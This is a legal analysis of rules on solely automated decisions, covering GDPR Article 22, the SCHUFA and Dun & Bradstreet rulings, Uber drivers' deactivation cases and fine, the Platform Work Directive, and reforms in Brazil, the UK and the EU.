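The contract exception also rested on the assumption that people are not harmed when they get what they asked for. Bygrave gave the example of an automated loan service that offers someone a loan but ignores a detail of their circumstances that would have entitled them to a larger one on better terms. The exception would still apply if the customer accepted the loan.

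Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because it collapsed if any one of its conditions failed. Even if someone met them all and objected, the organisation only had to review the criteria behind the decision critically, and it didn't have to change them.

### What the GDPR changed

When the EU was replacing the directive, the European Parliament wanted a stricter rule. Its draft barred profiling with significant effects from being based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required a human assessment and an explanation of the decision. This would have covered decisions by a loan officer who glances at each file and nearly always follows the score. Parliament's compromise with the member states left out "predominantly". Mendoza and Bygrave (2017) argue in *The Right Not to be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* that the omission confirms that "solely"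 is the only test.

| | Article 15 (1995) | Article 22 (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated evaluations of personal aspects, with legal or significant effects | Solely automated decisions, including profiling, with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Contract exception | Decision made in the course of a contract, if the person got what they asked for or had safeguards | Decision *necessary* for entering into or performing a contract |
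| Legal exception | A law authorises it and protects the person's interests | EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights, freedoms and interests |
| Consent exception | None | The person explicitly consents |
| Minimum safeguards | "Suitable measures", such as a chance to comment | Under contract or consent: human intervention, a chance to comment, and a right to contest the decision |
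| Sensitive data | No rule in the article | Use only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with safeguards |

Despite proposals to amend it, Article 22 still had these three exceptions when Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) summarised the law in November 2026.

Consent was the most surprising exception the GDPR added. The Commission had rejected it while drafting the directive, and Ireland was the only country in Europe that had allowed it. The danger is that people who need a loan will agree to most things on the application form. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which should rule out the worst cases, but regulators have to examine the forms to find them.

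Removing the phrase "certain personal aspects" seems to have widened the rule. Mendoza and Bygrave first argued that a decision still had to involve profiling. Bygrave later took the opposite view in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, arguing that profiling is now only one example of what the article covers.

The safeguards probably matter more than the general rule to the person affected by a decision. If an online lender shows that automated refusals are necessary for its contracts, it may let software refuse applicants, but anyone refused can demand that a human review the case, give the reviewer their side, and contest the result. In terms of the four designs for a refused loan, Article 22 combines a ban with review on request where an exception applies. Bygrave's later chapter calls this right to demand a proper human review the article's most valuable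 achievement. The article does not spell out the same minimum safeguards for decisions that a statute authorises, but the Court of Justice has since interpreted it as requiring them.

These safeguards apply only to people subject to a *solely* automated decision. If a bank employee spends two minutes on a file, forms a genuine opinion and refuses the loan, Article 22 doesn't apply, so the applicant has no right under it to a second review. She may be worse off than someone the software refused outright. Under other parts of the GDPR, she can still have wrong data corrected, and the bank must assess the risks in advance if its system evaluates people systematically and extensively, even when a human takes part in the decisions.

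### How much a human has to do

When organisations have said that a person was involved, courts have tended to believe them. In a later chapter, Bygrave found only a few cases on Article 22 or its forerunners, and organisations had won most of them on this point. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague ruled on a digital questionnaire that assessed the psychological condition of gun licence applicants, and an Austrian court ruled on software that estimated jobseekers' prospects. Both courts found that the decisions were not fully automated.

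The Article 29 Working Party, a committee of the national data protection authorities, took a harder line in its guidelines on automated decisions, adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. This rules out an assistant who must forward whatever the system produces, as well as someone who may change the result but doesn't understand what the score means.

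The test concerns the reviewer's authority and experience, while Bygrave's concerns what the reviewer did. A senior credit manager with full authority and twenty years' experience could pass the first test but fail Bygrave's by approving a batch of two hundred refusals in one morning. Djeffal finds the same split among commentators, some of whom look for qualifications and competence and others for actual influence on the decision. It seems sensible to require both, since a reviewer's authority doesn't help the applicant unless the reviewer uses it.

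Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but regulators apply Article 22 in their own cases. The Dutch authority did so in August 2026, when it fined Uber €825 million over automated suspensions of drivers. Uber has appealed the decision.

### A ban or a right to object?

Under Article 22, a person "shall have the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision. This could mean that organisations must not make such decisions unless an exception applies, or that they can make them until the person objects.

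The directive let member states choose between a ban and a right that individuals had to exercise, and their laws differed. Mendoza and Bygrave record that Belgium enacted a ban, while Norway, which also applied the directive, created a right. Italy did both, with a ban for courts and public authorities and a right to object to decisions by private firms.

Under the GDPR the regulators favoured a ban, while Bygrave thought that the wording and legislative history pointed to a right. A separate directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice, which the EU adopted on the same day, is good evidence for Bygrave's position. It requires member states to ensure that solely automated decisions are "prohibited" unless a law authorises them, which shows that the legislators could write an explicit ban when they wanted one. A third law adopted that day, on airline passenger records, is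 even more explicit. When software flags a passenger as a possible terrorist or serious criminal, a person must review the match individually by non-automated means.

On the other side, the three exceptions make little sense if the rule is only a right to object. A person who objected would get human reconsideration, which is almost the same as the human intervention that a person can request under the contract or consent exception.

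Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people must invoke matters in practice, because most people who receive an automated refusal do not know it exists. If the protection starts only on request, Djeffal warns, organisations may be tempted to ignore the rule and hope that nobody invokes it. A ban also lets a regulator act against a whole system without waiting for complaints.

In 2023, the Court of Justice held that Article 22 lays down a "prohibition in principle", and that an organisation can breach it even if no individual has invoked it.

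### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

That paragraph comes from *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union that is usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and other firms with information on people's creditworthiness. Its software compares a person with groups who share certain characteristics and uses those groups' past behaviour to calculate a score, which is the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan.

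OQ, as the court papers call her, was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

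In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was already an automated decision.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken the opposite view in 2014, when it considered SCHUFA's scoring under the German version of Article 15. It held that a decision is automated only if the organisation responsible for it relies on the score without examining the substance further. If a person still has to make the final decision, the score merely helps to prepare it.

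The GDPR does not define a decision, but its preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court of Justice found the concept broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. On the remaining condition, a significant effect, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court therefore held that the score played a "determining role", and that producing it was itself a decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it.

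Under this reasoning, the Court did not need to know which bank employee signed OQ's refusal, what that person had read, or whether they could have approved the application. Because low scores nearly always led to refusals, the Court treated the scoring itself as the decision. The Commission had hinted at something similar in 1992, when it objected to software that ranked job applicants by a personality test alone, even though a ranking does not itself reject anyone.

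If the Court had treated the score as only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from either company. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have owed her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions, because it had not made the "decision". The bank might have owed her one if its own decision counted as automated, but a bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The Court described this as a gap in legal protection and a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22. After the judgment, the agency itself is responsible for the score.

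A credit agency may therefore produce such scores only if one of the three exceptions applies. The only law put to the Court as a basis for an exception was a section of the German data protection act that regulates the *use* of scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this section complied with EU law. If it did not, SCHUFA had been breaking the prohibition. The Court left the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether the section complied, but told them that any national law authorising automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result.

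If an applicant's credit record still lists an outdated debt, a human reviewer at the credit agency may be more useful to her than one at the bank, because the agency holds the record and can correct it for every lender. But the agency's staff cannot grant her the loan, so she would have to apply again.

The Court gave no figure for how "strongly" a lender must rely on a score for the score itself to count as a decision. A lender that refuses 99 per cent of low scorers clearly meets the test, but one that refuses 70 per cent after looking at their income and savings might not. The same score could therefore be a decision when the agency sends it to the first lender and ordinary information when it sends it to the second. The agency can't tell which without knowing how lenders use its scores, and it now has a reason to want them to promise not to rely on the scores too much.

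The Court also didn't explain how much work a human must do for a decision to stop being solely automated. It didn't need to, because it treated the scoring as the decision and no human took part in the scoring. But its approach could lead to a different result in cases like GAMIN, where the CNIL accepted that the computer's sheet was only one element in a doctor's decision. A court that followed SCHUFA would want to know how often the doctors departed from the sheet. If they hardly ever did, it might well find that the software had made the decision.

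### The right to an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, but an explicit right to an explanation appears only in its non-binding preamble. Some scholars concluded in 2017 that no enforceable right to an explanation existed. Bygrave disagreed, arguing that people cannot fairly exercise their right to contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

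The Court of Justice of the European Union sided with the second view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she could not afford it. When she asked how the assessment worked, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her, however, indicated that her credit was very good.

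The Court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced in her case, so that she could use her rights under Article 22 to give her view and contest the decision. The agency therefore had to describe in plain language the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it.

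The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. This could be very effective. If the letter to the woman with the stale debt said that she would have got the loan without an unpaid debt of €900, she would know at once what was wrong and which document to send. Such an explanation may be harder to produce for a model that combines hundreds of variables, because many different changes would have altered the result.

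Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when doing so would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled out this blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

Some scholars doubt that explanations are the best protection. Djeffal argued against a uniform right to explanations, using the example of software that selects tax returns for closer inspection. If the tax office explained how the software worked, fraudsters could learn to avoid detection, and independent oversight might protect honest taxpayers better. Edwards and Veale, quoted in Bygrave's later chapter, doubt that most people want an explanation. They observe that in the cases that cause public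 outrage, the person affected usually wants the decision not to have happened.

CK had wanted a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had broken its duty to inform her. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce it because it thought the agency had already told her enough. When the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025, a court in Vienna still had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

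## Uber's drivers and the test of real human review

Between 2021 and 2026, two Dutch courts and the Dutch data protection authority decided whether anyone at Uber had really taken part in shutting drivers out of its app. Their answers differed, partly because they looked at different steps of the process and partly because Uber had to prove much more in some proceedings than in others. The drivers worked in Britain, Portugal and France, but the disputes ended up in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there.

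### How drivers lost their accounts

Uber drivers get their trips through the company's Driver app, so a driver whose account Uber deactivates earns nothing through the app until the account is restored. Uber's systems tracked drivers' behaviour and passengers' ratings. Either could trigger a deactivation, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, a trade-press report on the regulator's 2026 decision.

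The fraud software, called ERAF, applied dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, a case note by the law firm BDK Advokati. Reuters reported that Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to take needless detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (van Helden, 2021) adds that Uber accused some drivers of posing as both driver and passenger to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to pick out expensive rides before accepting them.

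Some of this is hard to tell from innocent conduct. A driver may take a detour because a bridge is closed, or accept a trip and then cancel because of a flat tyre. A fraud signal is therefore a reason to investigate, like a match between two benefits databases.

When the software gave such a signal, Uber temporarily blocked the account. Uber said that its Operational Risk team in Kraków then looked into the case, and that it closed an account permanently only if two team members agreed. It told the four drivers in the main court case that its decision was final. In its message to three of them, Uber accused them of fraud without saying what they had done.

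The process for low ratings was shorter. The regulator later found that a low score led to temporary deactivation and a persistently low score led to permanent deactivation. These cases involve no accusation to investigate, but a person might still notice that a driver's score had dropped because passengers were angry about a fare that Uber's software had set.

### Two judgments in fifteen days

On 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had dismissed six drivers by solely automated decisions. It annulled the decisions and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reported. But Uber had not appeared in court, so the drivers won by default. Uber blamed the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which had brought the case, for not following the proper procedure.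 An Uber spokesperson called the judgment "automatic and not considered", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*.

On 11 March the same court reached the opposite conclusion in a separate case brought by four drivers over deactivations for fraud. This time Uber appeared and described the Kraków team, its protocols and the rule that two employees had to agree. The court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, so Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply.

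In Dutch civil procedure, a statement that the other side does not contest counts as proven. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) points out that the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. The court accepted the drivers' account in February because Uber was absent, and Uber's account in March because the drivers did not dispute it, so neither judgment is much evidence of what happened in Kraków.

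The drivers could not easily dispute it, because a driver in London can say that nobody called but does not know whether two people in Poland spent ten seconds or an hour on the file. ADCU complained in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola* that the court had put the burden of proof on workers, who had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand to know how the automation worked.

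Uber had never told two of the four drivers what fraud it suspected, but the March ruling did order it to give them the personal data behind its decision so that they could check it, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. The right to this data does not depend on whether a human took part in the decision.

The court decided two related cases that day. In one, it found that Uber's automatic matching of drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to fall under Article 22, even though the system stopped pairing drivers with passengers who had once given them a single star. The other case was against Ola, a rival whose software docked a driver's pay when it classed a ride as invalid. The court held that these deductions were solely automated and significantly affected drivers, and it told Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision. Gellert and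 his co-authors knew of no earlier European judgment that had recognised such a right to an explanation.

Oddly, an Ola driver who had lost part of a fare could find out how the software worked, but an Uber driver who had lost the job could not, because Uber had described two employees whom the driver had never met.

### What was missing in 2023

The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had dismissed three of the four by solely automated decisions. Uber said that someone in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, the company had not shown that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

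On paper, Uber's procedure was quite good. Its protocols told employees to consider other facts and circumstances besides the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud. The court wanted evidence that this had happened, and did not get it:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions about these three drivers.
- The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted the three or given them a chance to tell their side.
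- It had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a driver after a temporary block and then decided, on the basis of that conversation, whether to close the account.

Uber could probably have supplied most of this without revealing its fraud rules. Dated notes from the three files would have helped, and so would an override rate. If the team had cleared one in five flagged drivers, for example, it would have been hard to call its work symbolic.

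The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with that driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court thought this made real human intervention plausible enough. The great advantage of an interview as evidence is that the driver can say whether it took place, whereas only Uber knows what its employees read. It is still an imperfect test, since a reviewer may decide a case carefully from the trip records alone, or may call the driver after making up their mind.

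Because of the interview, this driver also lost the right to an explanation. The court held that companies must provide information about the logic of a decision only when the decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this reading in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the judgments. The wording of the GDPR allows a broader one, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for information even though the decision was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian approach because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human finally makes. This driver's case is a fair example, since ERAF presumably triggered it too, and a person who has to answer an accusation in an interview needs to know where it came from.

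For the other three, the court required Uber to disclose the factors it had considered and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for the drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that these concerns might justify withholding some information, but not all of it. In linked judgments on the same day, it largely granted drivers' requests for information about how Uber and Ola matched passengers with drivers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud.

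### The penalty for not explaining

Six months later, two of the drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, were back in the District Court because Uber still hadn't explained. In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay them €584,000, with another €4,000 for every further day of delay.

*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the union ADCU, reports that Uber had given more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors that had counted against the drivers. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. The judge rejected this and wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business and revenue model. She refused to cap the penalty because an uncapped one gave Uber a reason to comply.

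By then these drivers had been litigating for about three years. They had established that the decisions were unlawful and that Uber owed them reasons, but they still did not have the reasons.

### The French complaint and the fine

Meanwhile, in 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 French drivers. The CNIL passed it to the Dutch authority, which leads GDPR cases against Uber because the company has its headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority began investigating in April 2021, as Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* notes.

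The complaint covered several issues, and the regulator dealt with them one at a time. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for not properly informing drivers about their data, and €290 million in July 2024 for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States. It ruled on the deactivations last, in August 2026, and fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR.

The case concerned Uber's conduct from 2018 to 2022. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The authority says Uber has since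 stopped the practice.

Uber has appealed and disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate suspended accounts without human review. It also contradicted the regulator on ratings, saying it had never automated permanent deactivation. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

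The argument about brevity raises a real legal question, because a two-hour block on a quiet day may not be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. A block of several days probably is significant enough for a driver who pays rent from the week's fares. The disagreement about permanent deactivation is factual, and Uber's records should settle it.

The figure of 126 helps Uber less than it seems to, because it covers only one year and one ground, while the regulator's finding also includes every driver whom the software suspended for suspected fraud over several years. The authority has not published a total. Still, the GDPR requires regulators to consider the number of people affected, and this fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, where the legal maximum is 4 per cent. A court could accept all the authority's findings and still reduce the fine.

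PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. In another collective case, Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation argues that Uber fails to inform drivers how automated processing affects their pay and the trips they get.

### Nominal review and no review

In fraud cases, the fine and the appeal judgment deal with successive steps. First, the software blocked the account, and the regulator found that no human took part. Then, according to Uber, two people in Kraków decided whether to make the block permanent, and the court found that Uber had not shown their review to be real. Uber's statement that it never permanently deactivated a suspected fraudster without human review therefore does not address the 2023 judgment, which was about the quality of that review.

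Nominal review and no review have the same legal result, but nominal review is much harder to prove. An investigator can establish that there was no review by looking at how the system works and seeing that a block follows a signal with nobody in between. Nominal review looks fine in a diagram of the process, so the investigator has to find out what the reviewers did, and the company holds nearly all of that evidence. The drivers won in 2023 because the appeal court expected Uber to produce it. Two years earlier, Uber had won on the same facts, with the same gap in the evidence.

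If a human must look first, as Verdier demands, a driver who really is cheating can carry on while the file waits. This seems a minor drawback when the suspected offence is charging false cancellation fees. But when a passenger accuses a driver of assault, most people would want Uber to block the driver first and investigate within hours. Article 22 allows this only through its exceptions, such as the one for contracts.

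### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has since adopted stricter rules for companies like Uber. The Platform Work Directive of October 2024 covers work that people find through apps, from food delivery to cleaning and translation. It presumes that these workers are employees if the platform directs and controls them. It also regulates what it calls algorithmic management, and those rules protect self-employed drivers as well.

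Under Article 10 of the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, so platforms cannot argue that a suspension was too short to matter. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. They may not dismiss or discipline these employees for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, and involve the workers' representatives.

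Article 11 entitles workers to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took *or supported*. This closes the gap Metikoš complained about, because workers no longer lose the explanation when a human was involved. A platform that suspends or closes an account must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. Under these rules, the three drivers whose messages from Uber contained no details would have known what they had to answer by the day the decision took effect.

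The directive does not specify how long a reviewer must spend on a file or how often reviewers should disagree with the software. A platform could still have a tired employee click through a list of flagged accounts and call each click a human decision. But it would have to give written reasons for each decision, and a driver could use reasons that only repeat the software's output as evidence.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian report based on a count by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of it into law, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported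 that eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft days before the deadline. The organisation suspected that some were waiting in the hope that the EU would weaken the directive, since employers' groups had already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of it.

The Commission can now take the late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers. France, where the complaint against Uber began, and the Netherlands, whose courts and regulator dealt with it, were not among the four governments that met the deadline. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law implements it. For now, a driver in Paris or Amsterdam who loses an account has to rely on Article 22, and the company can still defend its decision by saying that someone looked at the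 file.

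## How Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU reopened the rule

Uber could have complied with Article 22 by having competent people review its software's decisions and keeping records of what they did. That costs money, and companies and ministers have argued for years that the law should require less. Brazil loosened its rule before it took effect. Britain replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025, and since November of that year the EU institutions have been arguing about whether to amend the original.

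| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, data protection law, Article 20 | A person may request review "by a natural person" of solely automated decisions that affect their interests | A person may request review of those decisions |
| United Kingdom, Article 22, now Articles 22A to 22D | A person has the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents | An organisation may make such decisions if it provides four safeguards. A stricter rule applies if the decision uses sensitive data |
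| EU, Article 22, as the Commission proposed to amend it | The same as the old British rule | Such a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only under the same three exceptions, but the contract exception applies "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" |

### Three words in Brazil

Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which dates from August 2018, borrows much from the GDPR but never prohibited automated decisions. Article 20 let people ask for a review by a human being (*por pessoa natural*) of any decision that was based solely on automated processing and affected their interests, expressly including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. This was broader than the European rule in one respect, because the effect on the person did not have to be significant.

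The words *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person") stayed in Article 20 for four months. On 27 December 2018, a few days before he left office, President Michel Temer deleted them through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into a statute. The same measure set up the data protection authority that the new law needed. Most of the LGPD took effect only in September 2020, so no Brazilian ever used the right in its original form.

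When Congress converted the measure into a statute, it tried to restore the human reviewer by adding a paragraph that required a natural person to carry out the review, under regulations that the new authority would write. The authority would have had to consider the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the statute on 8 July 2019 but vetoed this paragraph.

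In the veto message, he argued that requiring human review of every solely automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially startups'. He said it would also interfere with banks' credit risk analysis, which would leave consumers with less credit on worse terms and in turn affect inflation and monetary policy.

The worry about startups has some merit, since a lender with a dozen employees and an app may have nobody who knows how to assess a loan. But the paragraph required human review only on request and let the regulator go easier on small firms, a point the message omitted. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, one applicant in a hundred asks for a review, and each review takes ten minutes. The reviews would take about 170 hours, or a month's work for one employee. If one in five asked, the lender would need about two full-time reviewers,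 a noticeable expense for a small firm but not for a bank. Neither workload seems large enough to affect the inflation rate.

Brazilian lenders were also used to the basic idea, because a 2011 law on credit records let consumers ask a lender to review a decision it had made exclusively by automated means. That law did not specify who had to do the review.

Congress needs an absolute majority in both houses to override a veto. Later in 2019 it overrode Bolsonaro's vetoes of some penalties in the same statute, but his veto on human review stood.

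Article 20 therefore gives people a right to a review but leaves open whether a person or software conducts it. Read literally, it might allow a bank to run the application through the software again. If the data hasn't changed, the answer will be the same, and it is difficult to call that a review. A more sensible reading would require the bank to consider whatever the applicant has pointed out. Software might do this quite well when the record lists a debt that has already been paid. The applicant sends proof of payment, the bank corrects the record, and the program produces a new score. Software would do much worse with an applicant who missed payments while in hospital, if the program has no field for that.

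Article 20 also requires the organisation to provide, on request, clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, as long as this doesn't reveal trade secrets. If the organisation withholds the information for that reason, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. This is a sensible answer to the secrecy problem that SCHUFA and Uber raised in Europe, although it makes the applicant depend on an authority with many other duties.

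Brazil's courts have begun to work out what a review involves. In June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for questions of federal law, ruled in the case of a driver removed by a ride-hailing platform. It held that a platform may suspend a driver immediately when the accusation is serious, but that the driver is entitled to know the reason and to ask for a review with a chance to present a defence. That November the data protection authority opened a public consultation on how to apply Article 20. In December the Senate passed a bill on artificial intelligence and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The bill would give people affected by high-risk systems a right to human review, depending on the context, the risk and the state of the technology. If it becomes law, it will restore some of what Bolsonaro vetoed, under a different statute.

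### Britain changes the default

Britain kept the GDPR's text, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. In 2021 a taskforce of three Conservative MPs, whom Boris Johnson had asked to look for regulatory benefits of Brexit, recommended abolishing the article. They objected that it made automation expensive because firms had to run a manual process alongside the automated one. That September the government consulted on the idea in *Data: a new direction*, which suggested that as automated decisions became more common, keeping people available to review them might no longer be practicable or proportionate. Without the article, the general rules of data protection would still have applied.

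The ICO, which would have had to enforce whatever replaced Article 22, replied that removing the right to human review was not in people's interests and would probably reduce their trust in AI. It suggested extending the article to *partly* automated decisions instead, much as the European Parliament had once wanted for the GDPR. Most respondents to the consultation also opposed abolition, and the government dropped the proposal in June 2022.

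The UK government decided to rewrite the article instead. Two Conservative bills to do this failed to become law before the 2024 election. Labour then reused much of their text in its own bill, which became the Data (Use and Access) Act on 19 June 2025. The new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026.

Under the old article, an organisation could let software make a significant decision alone only under one of three exceptions. It can now do so on almost any legal ground for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. The main ground it cannot use for these decisions is a new one called "recognised legitimate interests", which covers purposes such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people. That ground does not require organisations to weigh their interests against the individual's.

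An online lender, for example, no longer has to show that automation was necessary for the contract. In return, the organisation must provide four safeguards: it must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The stricter rule covers decisions based even partly on special categories of data under data protection law, such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. For these decisions, the old prohibition remains in substance. Software may decide alone only if the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or if the processing serves a substantial public interest and the decision either is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. An employer whose software took account of union membership would have great difficulty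 meeting these conditions. The special categories do not include income, debts, criminal convictions or postcodes, even where a postcode is a fair guide to ethnic origin.

All of this depends on whether a decision is solely automated, which under the Act means that "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. A loan officer who sees only a computed score is therefore less likely to count as meaningfully involved than one who also reads the bank statements. The Act does not define "meaningful". Most of the detail comes from draft guidance that the ICO issued in March 2026, which requires a reviewer with real discretion in every case. The Act also allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to depart from that guidance by listing situations that do or do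 not count as meaningful involvement.

The police have a separate version of these rules. A force may withhold the safeguards from someone if, for example, telling them about the decision would obstruct an investigation. It must then have the decision reconsidered, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. This review happens automatically, even if the suspect doesn't know about the decision, whereas a loan applicant has to ask for one.

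Digital rights groups, including the Open Rights Group, objected that the Act leaves individuals to challenge automated decisions that organisations previously had to justify. They are right, and the change matters most for people who never complain. A lender that automated its refusals without a valid exception used to be breaking the law even if no applicant objected. It now complies as long as the safeguards exist and work, whether or not anyone uses them.

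On the other hand, the change gives companies less reason to use nominal human review. If a company in Britain claims that an employee made its decisions and the claim fails, it owes its customers four safeguards that it could have offered from the start. Some companies will still pretend that employees decide, because handling complaints costs money.

A London driver suspended by software can therefore no longer win just by proving that no one reviewed his case first. He can still win if the company told him too little to respond or gave him no way to reach a person. Uber's messages to the three drivers in the Amsterdam case would probably fail that test.

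The flow of personal data from the EU to Britain depends on a formal finding that British law offers essentially equivalent protection. The Commission renewed that finding in December 2025, though the EU could have treated the Act as a reason to restrict the flow. A month earlier, the Commission had proposed loosening Article 22 itself.

### What the Commission proposed

The Digital Omnibus of November 2025 is a package of amendments to many EU laws, covering the GDPR, cookie banners, data sharing and reports of cyberattacks. A separate omnibus, which delayed parts of the AI Act, passed more quickly. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expected the Digital Omnibus to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. That estimate covers the whole package, so it doesn't measure what Article 22 costs.

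The proposal made two changes to the rule on automated decisions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the package. It turned a right not to be subject to such decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It also let organisations use the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision.

The change from a right to a list of conditions attracted a lot of criticism. *Beyond Simplification*, a position paper by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, argues that moving "from a prohibition with exceptions to a permission with conditions" makes automation look generally acceptable. That may be true of the tone, but the legal difference is smaller, because a rule that allows something *only* in three situations forbids it in all others. The new wording would even have confirmed the Court of Justice's view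 that Article 22 is a ban. But it would have removed the language of individual rights, which judges take into account when they interpret a text.

The change to the contract exception matters more in practice because it concerns the word "necessary". A bank employee can always decide on a loan, so on a strict reading automation is never necessary for one, and the exception would almost never apply. The Commission wanted to rule out that reading. It also proposed a recital, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Under the recital, an organisation should choose the less intrusive method if several automated methods would work equally well. This test covers only automated methods and doesn't compare them with a decision by a person.

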